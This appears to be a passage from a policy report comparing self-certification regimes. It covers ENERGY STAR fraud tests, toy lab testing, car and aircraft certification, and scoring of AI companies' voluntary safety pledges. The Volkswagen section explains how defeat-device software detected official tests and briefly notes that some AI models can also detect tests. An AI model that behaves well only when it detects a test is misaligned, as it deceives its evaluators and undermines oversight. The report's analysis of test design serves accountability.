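European inspectors measure how many products on sale break the rules. In 2009 and 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, measured how easily false declarations got accepted under ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran the label together at the time. Little physical danger was at stake, but federal agencies had to buy labeled or similarly efficient goods, and nearly $300 million in state rebates depended on the label.

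For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone. Nobody from the program phoned or visited them. All four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks and got access to the logos before they had an approved product.

The investigators then submitted 20 invented products with made-up data that met the program's requirements on paper. The program approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. The investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list, so an official asked whether the figure was right. The fake company confirmed it by email without sending evidence, and the program approved the dehumidifier.

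The most famous product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its model name was "Black Gold", and it was described as "surprisingly quiet". An automated system handled such applications and flagged only unusual energy figures. The clock's figures were plausible, and EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description.

Real companies soon found the fake firms on the ENERGY STAR website and contacted them. One asked to place large recurring orders for a power adapter that didn't exist.

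The 75% approval rate estimates how likely the program was to accept a false declaration, not what share of labeled products were fraudulent. The share of companies that lied could have been tiny. GAO also deliberately left out what happened after approval. Officials said they tested some high-volume products bought from shops and that competitors reported each other. Competitors' complaints had led the Department of Energy to challenge LG's efficiency figures for some refrigerators. But competitors can only test products they can buy, so they would not have exposed the alarm clock.

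The officials also thought that a warning on the application forms, which cited the law against false statements to the government, deterred cheats. GAO pointed out that the warning cited the wrong part of the US Code and was missing from some forms.

### What outside verification added

Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent body, which allows a small comparison within GAO's test.

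| | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed outside verification (4) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Company's word was enough (16) | 14 | 0 | 2 |

If outside verification had made no difference, the chance that both rejections would fall among the three products that required it and got an answer would have been about 2%. GAO didn't assign the requirement at random, and the numbers are very small, but this is fairly good evidence that verification stopped false claims.

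Third-party verification exposed a false claim only when officials contacted the verifier. The fake company said that a designated testing institute had tested its ventilating fan. Officials asked the institute, learned that it had never seen the fan, and rejected the product. For a room air cleaner, the form required a file number from Underwriters Laboratories. The investigators left the box blank and later said by email that the product met the standard. The program approved the air cleaner in 11 days, although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

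Even before GAO published its report, the EPA had planned to have independent laboratories test most types of product before approval. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the program changed its certification process after the embarrassing report. From 2011, an independent body had to certify each product based on tests in an EPA-recognized laboratory. The certifying bodies also retested some models each year.

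GAO doesn't appear to have repeated its covert test under the new rules, so there is no direct measure of how much they helped. The alarm clock would very likely be rejected today, because a laboratory would need a physical unit to test. It is harder to know whether the change reduced exaggeration by real manufacturers. Manufacturers pay the certifying bodies, which gives those bodies some of the incentives TRUSTe had, although an energy test with a numerical result leaves less room for leniency than a privacy review.

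In 2025, the EPA drafted plans to eliminate ENERGY STAR. Congress instead gave the program $33 million in early 2026, slightly more than in 2024, according to Manila Bulletin's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump* (2026). Weeks later, on March 3, the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed to move the program's leadership to the Department of Energy. The transfer is due to finish in July 2027, according to the EPA's *ENERGY STAR* status page.

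The move makes some sense because the Department of Energy already writes the test procedures that the label relies on. Its recent enforcement record is less encouraging. In *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond found little public sign that the Department was enforcing its own mandatory efficiency rules in the 14 months before the agreement. That changed on the day of the agreement, when the Department sued Friedrich, an appliance company.

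### Outside laboratories for children's products

In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many because Chinese factories had used lead paint. Lead paint on toys had been illegal in the United States since the 1970s. The standard was clear and toys were easy to test against it, but the companies had relied on suppliers' assurances, and the government rarely tested toys before they went on sale.

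Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. A company that makes or imports a children's product must now have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted. The company then issues a Children's Product Certificate based on the results. For most other regulated goods, such as adult clothing or mattresses, a company issues a General Certificate of Conformity and can rely on its own tests. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains both certificates in its guide *CPSC eFiling Begins July 2026*.

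The children's certificate is only partly self-certification, because the company signs it but needs test results from a laboratory. The company usually chooses and pays the laboratory. The CPSC can even accept a laboratory that the manufacturer owns, if it is satisfied that the manufacturer can't influence the results.

Toy recalls then fell from about 170 in fiscal year 2008 to fewer than 40 in 2011. Stricter lead limits over the same period should by themselves have led to more recalls, so the fall probably reflects some real improvement. But recalls also depend on how hard officials look, and they looked unusually hard just after the scandal. Manufacturers were also frightened and would have taken more care with paint under any law. Because the laboratory requirement, the tighter limits and the bad publicity came at the same time, we can't tell from the recall figures how much each contributed.

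For years, importers could keep certificates on file and show them only if an official asked. Since July 8, 2026, they have had to submit the certificate data electronically before regulated products enter the country (CPSC, 2026). In January 2027, the requirement extends to goods that pass through foreign trade zones, where importers can store products before formally bringing them into the country. The rule covers shipments of any size, including a single toy mailed to a customer. Product Law Perspective's *New CPSC eFiling Requirement* (2026) notes that a missing or false certificate breaks the law and can bring civil penalties.

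The new system lets officials compare millions of declarations by computer and choose which shipments to open, but it doesn't require any new testing. A certificate for a children's product must name the laboratory, so the CPSC could ask that laboratory whether it tested the toy, as ENERGY STAR officials did with the imaginary fan. If nobody asks, a dishonest importer can get away with naming a respectable laboratory that never tested the product. The system is too new to have produced results, and it doesn't cover American manufacturers, who must still certify their products but don't have to file the certificates.

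### The case for self-declaration

Self-declaration lets honest companies sell quickly. GAO's fake refrigerator appeared on the ENERGY STAR list within a day of its application, which is alarming, but a real manufacturer's refrigerator would have been listed just as quickly. The European Commission praised the "lean un-bureaucratic" way in which toys and electrical goods reach the European market. EU product rules cover goods worth about €2.4 trillion a year, and a government that insisted on approving each new product would need a huge staff or would make companies wait a long time.

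Outside tests also cost small companies more per item. If a laboratory charges $1,000 to test a wooden train, a company that sells 100,000 trains pays one cent for each, while a craftsman who sells 50 pays $20 for each and may stop making them. Small American toy makers complained about this after 2008, and in 2011 Congress let small-batch producers skip some of the outside tests, though not the test for lead paint.

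Carnahan and Phelps recommend self-declaration for low-risk goods, and an ordinary desk lamp from a known manufacturer is a good candidate. If the lamp is defective, an inspector can measure the fault, the manufacturer can recall the product, and most buyers will have lost only the use of a lamp. Self-declaration is poorly suited to toys that may contain lead paint, because parents can't see the lead and a recall can't undo the harm to a child who has already swallowed it.

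The parcel checks are weaker evidence against self-declaration than they seem. Many of the sellers had omitted labels and documents that existing rules require, and they could have omitted a mandatory report from an outside laboratory too. Requiring the report would help only if customs officers or marketplaces refused goods without it. Companies that follow the rules would also bear a testing cost that their dishonest competitors avoid.

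## Cars and aircraft approved by their own makers

American car makers self-certify that their cars are safe, and the government tests a few cars after they go on sale. Aircraft instead need government approval before they can carry passengers, but the government delegates much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees.

### How American cars are certified

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set minimum safety standards for cars, enforce them and order recalls, according to a National Academies report on vehicle electronics. A manufacturer must certify that each vehicle meets the standards and can then sell it without anyone's approval. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), doesn't issue approvals or stickers, according to its *OVSC Mission*.

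The standards cover brakes, seat belts, roof strength, child seats and dozens of other things. Each year NHTSA chooses some vehicles and buys them from ordinary dealerships, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. It sends them to independent laboratories under contract. If a car seems to fail, the manufacturer may examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. NHTSA then decides whether to press for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses can argue its case at a public hearing, after which the agency can order the recall and seek fines.

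NHTSA publishes its test procedures as a guide for manufacturers. It advises them to test more severely than the procedures require, and warns that a company that runs only the published tests can't be sure its cars comply. NHTSA (2020) confirmed in a notice on enforcement that manufacturers don't have to build cars on which it could run the official tests. This allows unusual designs, such as a vehicle without a steering wheel, but makes it harder to check manufacturers' declarations that those vehicles comply.

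In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new car model. The authority or a laboratory it has designated tests examples of the model, and the manufacturer then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type. For a long time, European governments did little testing after approval. Since 2020, EU law has required them to check some cars already on the market.

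### What the car record shows

NHTSA doesn't appear to publish a yearly total of the models it tests or the share that fail, so there is no figure for cars to compare with the 28% from the Privacy Shield spot checks. In the 1980s, GAO found that NHTSA had not tested compliance with 10 of its 39 testable standards for at least six years, and had never tested three others. A manufacturer that noticed the pattern could have neglected those standards at little risk. Cases took from less than a year to seven years to resolve.

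Recall totals are hard to interpret. Recalls covered 16.3 million vehicles and parts in 2013 and 87.5 million in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Much of the increase came from two scandals, over General Motors ignition switches and Takata airbags, which also made manufacturers and officials quicker to recall other cars. The increase therefore doesn't mean that cars became five times as dangerous.

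Many recalls don't involve false certification. A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, because the standards don't cover every hazard. NHTSA therefore also investigates defects, using complaints, crash reports and data that manufacturers must submit.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General has audited these investigations repeatedly since 2002 and keeps finding problems. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) describes an audit that followed the ignition switch recalls and found weaknesses in data analysis, staffing, training and NHTSA's use of its powers over manufacturers. The inspector general found more problems in 2018, although NHTSA seems to have carried out the recommendations from both audits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*.

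DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) appears to be the latest audit of defect investigations. NHTSA aimed to finish a preliminary investigation in 120 days and the full engineering analysis in under a year, Motor1 reports. It missed its targets in 33 of the 35 investigations the auditors sampled, according to The Independent. Managers had already tried regular reviews and tighter timelines without success (Insurance Journal, 2023). People keep driving the cars during these delays, even though a late investigation can still reach the right answer.

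### Why cars seem to do better than privacy

Despite these audits, car self-certification has a better reputation than the privacy schemes, with good reason. Car standards are mostly physical and measurable, so NHTSA can find a substantive violation by buying a car and crashing it, without the manufacturer's cooperation, whereas the FTC would need access to a company's databases. Dangerous cars also leave evidence such as wrecks, police reports, insurance claims and lawsuits, while people often can't see any evidence that their data has been misused.

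A car manufacturer also has more to lose. It can't vanish like a small online seller. A recall is expensive even without a fine, and hiding a problem can cost far more. According to DOT OIG testimony, Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for concealing information about defects from NHTSA, while most companies that made false Safe Harbor claims paid nothing.

Defenders of self-certification can also point to an estimate, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that vehicle safety technologies have saved more than 600,000 lives in the United States and that the risk of dying fell by 56%.

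But this is evidence for having safety standards, and only weak evidence about who should certify that cars meet them. Seat belts account for 329,000 of the lives saved, more than half. They saved about 800 people a year until states let police fine drivers and passengers who didn't wear them, after which the number rose to 6,000 a year. European road deaths have also fallen a great deal under type approval. A critic could add that when NHTSA takes over a year to investigate a defect, the public relies on manufacturers to find and report their own mistakes, which Toyota failed to do.

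These advantages depend on the test being honest.

 The Volkswagen case shows how a manufacturer can pass a precise, physical test with a car that breaks the rules on the road.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Under emissions rules, unlike safety rules, a manufacturer needs a "certificate of conformity" from the EPA before it can sell a car in the United States, but it runs much of the testing itself. It also tests cars after production, and the EPA then checks a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015).

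Adjusting a diesel engine to produce less nitrogen oxide, which contributes to smog, tends to increase soot or fuel use. Volkswagen avoided this trade-off with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during an official test. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

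Outside researchers found the problem, which neither Volkswagen's tests of cars in use nor the EPA's laboratory checks had revealed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It hired researchers at West Virginia University, who put measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens far exceeded the American emissions limits, but the BMW met them, which showed that a diesel could.

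The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix. It admitted to the device in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The device was in nearly half a million American cars and reportedly 11 million worldwide.

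In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, or about $30,000 per affected car, mostly on buying back cars and compensating owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The FTC also sued Volkswagen over its "clean diesel" advertising, under the same ban on deception it had used against Directors Desk.

These penalties were enormous, but a large penalty deters only a company that expects to be caught. If Volkswagen's managers had put the chance of discovery at 1%, a $20 billion loss would have counted as an expected loss of $200 million. They had some reason for confidence, since their software beat every test regulators normally ran.

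Europe's system also missed Volkswagen's software, though Yacobucci points out that it relied more on government testing before sale. Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would be, and that mattered more than who ran it.

### What a known test can miss

More testing usually makes a bad product easier to catch. If each test has a chance *p* of revealing a fault, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests reveal it is:

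1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault shows up in one test out of five, ten tests have an 89% chance of finding it. But if the product always behaves well in the standard test, the chance is zero, even after a thousand tests. Adding more of the same tests then only makes the regulator more confident in a wrong answer.

A manufacturer that knows the test can benefit without cheating, by designing for the test conditions and giving less attention to everything else. The International Council on Clean Transportation found other diesels that exceeded the limits in real use, although in September 2015 regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using a defeat device in that investigation. NHTSA's advice to test beyond the published procedures addresses the same weakness.

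Regulators had plenty of warning about defeat devices. The EPA had been finding them since the 1970s, including at Volkswagen in 1973, and Honda paid $267 million in 1998 to settle a defeat-device case. A week after the Volkswagen announcement, the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests to expose the devices. Unannounced tests, tests in ordinary use and software inspections all make cheating harder, and they matter for any product that can detect a test, including some AI models.

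A published test still has advantages, because laboratories can repeat it, manufacturers know what they must achieve, and a company can challenge a faulty result. An unpredictable road test has less of these advantages, since traffic, weather and driving style affect emissions. It is probably sensible to use both, with a fixed test to define the standard and varied tests to check that the product behaves the same way in other conditions.

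### Delegation at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new aircraft model before airlines can use it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and for more than 50 years it has authorized outsiders, including manufacturers' employees, to do some of the work. Under a program that began in 2005, Boeing has a unit whose members decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of a design meet the rules. At the time of the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives.

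A car maker certifies its cars on its own behalf, whereas an authorized representative at Boeing is paid by the company but acts for the government. A company may lie to the regulator under either system, but under delegation the regulator may also fail to learn what its own representatives know.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how this went wrong. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 approval tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Delegation was supposed to free the FAA to concentrate on new and safety-critical features, but the FAA didn't recognize the aircraft's most dangerous new feature as safety-critical.

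That feature was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. The MAX had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

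This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

### What the FAA did not hear about MCAS

The House committee identified four matters that authorized representatives knew about and apparently never reported to the FAA.

| Year | What Boeing knew or did | What its authorized representatives did |
|---|---|---|
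| 2012 | A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four learned of it, and there is no evidence that any told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system | One agreed to the plan, and there is no evidence that he or she told the FAA |
| 2016 | A test flight raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | One raised the concerns inside Boeing but did not inform the FAA |
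| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | One knew and did not inform the FAA |

The simulator result should have worried everyone who saw it, because FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company told the committee that it had found no record of sharing those documents with the FAA, and that it had not been required to.

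Boeing wanted to play down MCAS because, according to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the discount for this one customer would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

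In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that could act at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who served as authorized representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower rate would be troubling among people who are supposed to represent the government.

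### How far delegation explains the crashes

The committee concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is often harsh, but much of its evidence is Boeing's own emails and presentations. A 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general supports its main point. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

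The same audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House committee acknowledged that, in some cases, the representatives broke no FAA rule by staying silent. The rules didn't require Boeing to report some of the most important facts, and the FAA didn't ask enough questions to find them, so the disaster wasn't simply a case of a company falsely declaring that it had met a standard.

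Delegation also has a good record to weigh against the MAX crashes. It was widespread from 2010 to 2018, when American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. Boeing's employees also know its aircraft better than any government inspector could. The committee replied that the safety record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Delegation can work well for familiar designs and still miss a dangerous new one, so both claims can be true.

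FAA employees might not have stopped Boeing even if they had kept more of the certification work. The committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including over lightning protection on the 787. Senate Commerce Committee staff later found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

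### The reform and the return of Boeing's powers

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, and how those systems can fail. The FAA must approve the members of a manufacturer's delegated unit and check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features. The act also bans managers from interfering with the unit's members.

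The duty to disclose is probably the most useful change, because it doesn't depend on a representative's courage. An engineer who reports a failure to the FAA is now helping Boeing obey the law. But the FAA still has to understand what it receives, and it can miss important facts in thousands of pages.

The act also set up an expert panel to review delegation and safety culture. The panel went through 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted seven surveys and held over 250 interviews, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator's report on Boeing*. In 2024, more than three years after the reform, it reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

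Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA had let Boeing issue these certificates on its behalf, but it withdrew that power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022.

Taking back the certificates did not guarantee good workmanship. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, even though the FAA had been issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft itself for four years. An official inspecting a finished aircraft can't easily see bolts behind a panel, so inspectors on the factory floor during assembly may help more.

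The FAA gave a similar reason for returning some of the work. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks, which freed inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA (2025)). Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates. On July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA (2026)).

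Alternating weeks between Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors was a sensible trial, because if the representatives had been much more lenient, the findings should have shown it. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the weeks and had every reason to be careful, so the trial is weaker evidence of how its representatives will behave once the FAA is watching less closely.

The decision also covers only certificates for individual aircraft. Airways notes that it doesn't mean Boeing is certifying the designs of the MAX or the 787. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether Boeing's representatives would now report a problem like MCAS, which was part of the approved design and would have been present even in a perfectly built aircraft.

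## AI pledges to governments: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

Volkswagen and Boeing had to meet rules that governments wrote and could enforce. When governments first asked AI companies for safety promises, they settled for voluntary commitments without legal force. Companies gave one set to the White House in 2023 and another to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

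### The White House commitments

Seven companies announced the first set of pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior before others do (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each major new model. They also promised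 to research AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where these promises concerned particular models, the July text covered only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, that text committed a company whose models always trailed the leaders to very little. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September signers, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This brought in new models from companies behind the frontier, but it still left out less powerful new models and everything a company was already selling.

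The White House kept no register of which companies were fulfilling their promises, appointed nobody to check compliance, and set no renewal date or penalty for breaking them. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a company that broke its public promises could still face an FTC case under Section 5.

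### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, and the others included xAI, the French company Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu and South Korea's Samsung and Naver. Four more companies joined later.

The main promise was unusually easy to check. Each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, the framework should set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no measures could keep them there, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

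Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own standard. It is meant to take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it could choose a very high threshold and keep its promise without changing anything it does. It may also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

This flexibility had a purpose. In 2024, tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon were less reliable than laboratory tests of toys, and a fixed threshold could have been wrong within a year. But the governments also left out the parts of a certification scheme that need no advanced science. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies that signed but not which of them are complying, and it includes no renewal date, official checker or penalty.

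### Turning vague promises into a test

The most thorough check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and policies.

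Scoring the promises took considerable interpretation. For example, the companies had agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product, but the White House didn't explain what would count as empowering them. The researchers awarded the point if a company's documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both.

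Only Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described safety assessments before launch and teams with the authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed because its documents didn't mention a trust and safety team, although it had a Safety and Security Committee. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the company had empowered it. Another reader could reasonably have given OpenAI the point or denied it to Google.

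Two researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Two people flipping coins to choose yes or no would have agreed on about half, so 76% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed the other 117 pairs and settled on a score for each. Trained researchers with written criteria disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a company could easily read the original promises in the way that suited it best.

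### How the companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Helping users recognize AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% |
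| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 92% average overstates how well the companies did, because eight of them didn't make models that produce audio or images and received full marks on that commitment by default. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, partly because most of them had adopted an industry standard for labeling AI-generated content.

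The average score of 17% for model weights, with eleven companies at zero, includes a zero for Palantir, which doesn't appear to train frontier models. The paper's detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Leaving Palantir out seems fairest and gives 18%, so the conclusion is about the same.

Points awarded by default also raise the overall average. The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, of which 35 went to companies that didn't make the relevant kind of model. Without those 35 decisions, the average is:

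(256 − 35) ÷ (480 − 35) = 49.7%

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signers also scored higher than the September ones (69% against 45%). These differences don't show that joining the Forum or signing early made companies more careful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Companies that train large models also write long technical reports about them that contain evidence for many of the indicators.

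The scores don't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government, though it wasn't clear that members shared information about risks there. To measure the effect of the pledges, the researchers would have needed scores from before July 2023 or a comparison with similar companies that never signed.

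### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. It doesn't prove the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have had excellent security for its model weights without disclosing it.

Companies can justify silence about security more easily than about other areas, because describing their defenses in detail can help attackers. But they can still disclose some information without going into that much detail. Anthropic mentions a program against insider threats in its policy, and OpenAI has described the system it uses to control access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic still lost a point because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to the weights. The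 lost point probably reflects the policy's wording more than a weakness in Anthropic's security.

Zeros are more informative for the commitment to reward outsiders, because a bounty program works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero on both indicators for this commitment. Some of them hardly trained models of their own, but it is hard to think of another innocent explanation.

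The strongest evidence of broken promises comes from the reports that companies had agreed to publish. These were supposed to include safety evaluation results, but only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for including them. Some of the other eleven could argue that the pledge did not cover their main model, but any whose model was covered broke the pledge by omitting the results.

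The scoring was sometimes generous and sometimes strict. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million AI education fund, but OpenAI got no point for helping citizens understand AI because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its nature, limits or effects.

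Companies tend to judge themselves more kindly than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had publicly released material about its models. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting, but thought information sharing required more than that. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments and what it has done about it, though they did not endorse everything on the page. They recommended that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. Writing such a report would cost a company very little compared with training a model.

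### Who published a safety framework

METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had counted twelve published policies by March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. One of them, from xAI, was still a draft. The December update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve.

The organization's running list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names the companies that hadn't published. It gives this picture for late 2025:

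| | First 16 signers | Four later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarized how it already governed AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The promise to publish a framework made no exception for companies whose models weren't advanced enough to count as "frontier AI", which the Seoul text limits to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Some of the companies in the last row might say their models fell short of that definition, but a company that expected never to train a frontier model had little reason to sign.

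Besides publishing a policy, companies that signed the Seoul text were supposed to set thresholds and commit to stopping both development and deployment if they couldn't control the risks. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies, or 30% of the twenty signers, had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is a rough measure of who kept the promise, because METR cataloged the policies without grading them.

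The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, did grade them. According to its press release, reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten of the first sixteen signers had fallen short on at least part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group counted Meta among the ten, although Meta's policy contains all three elements in METR's catalog. Such disagreements are hard to settle, in part because the frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which studied the same twelve companies' frameworks, found that vague wording made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept their commitments.

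### xAI's missed deadlines

Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but it was largely placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company then set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version and missed it, Wiggers (2025) reported a few days later in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. A more complete framework appeared in August, six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after xAI's own.

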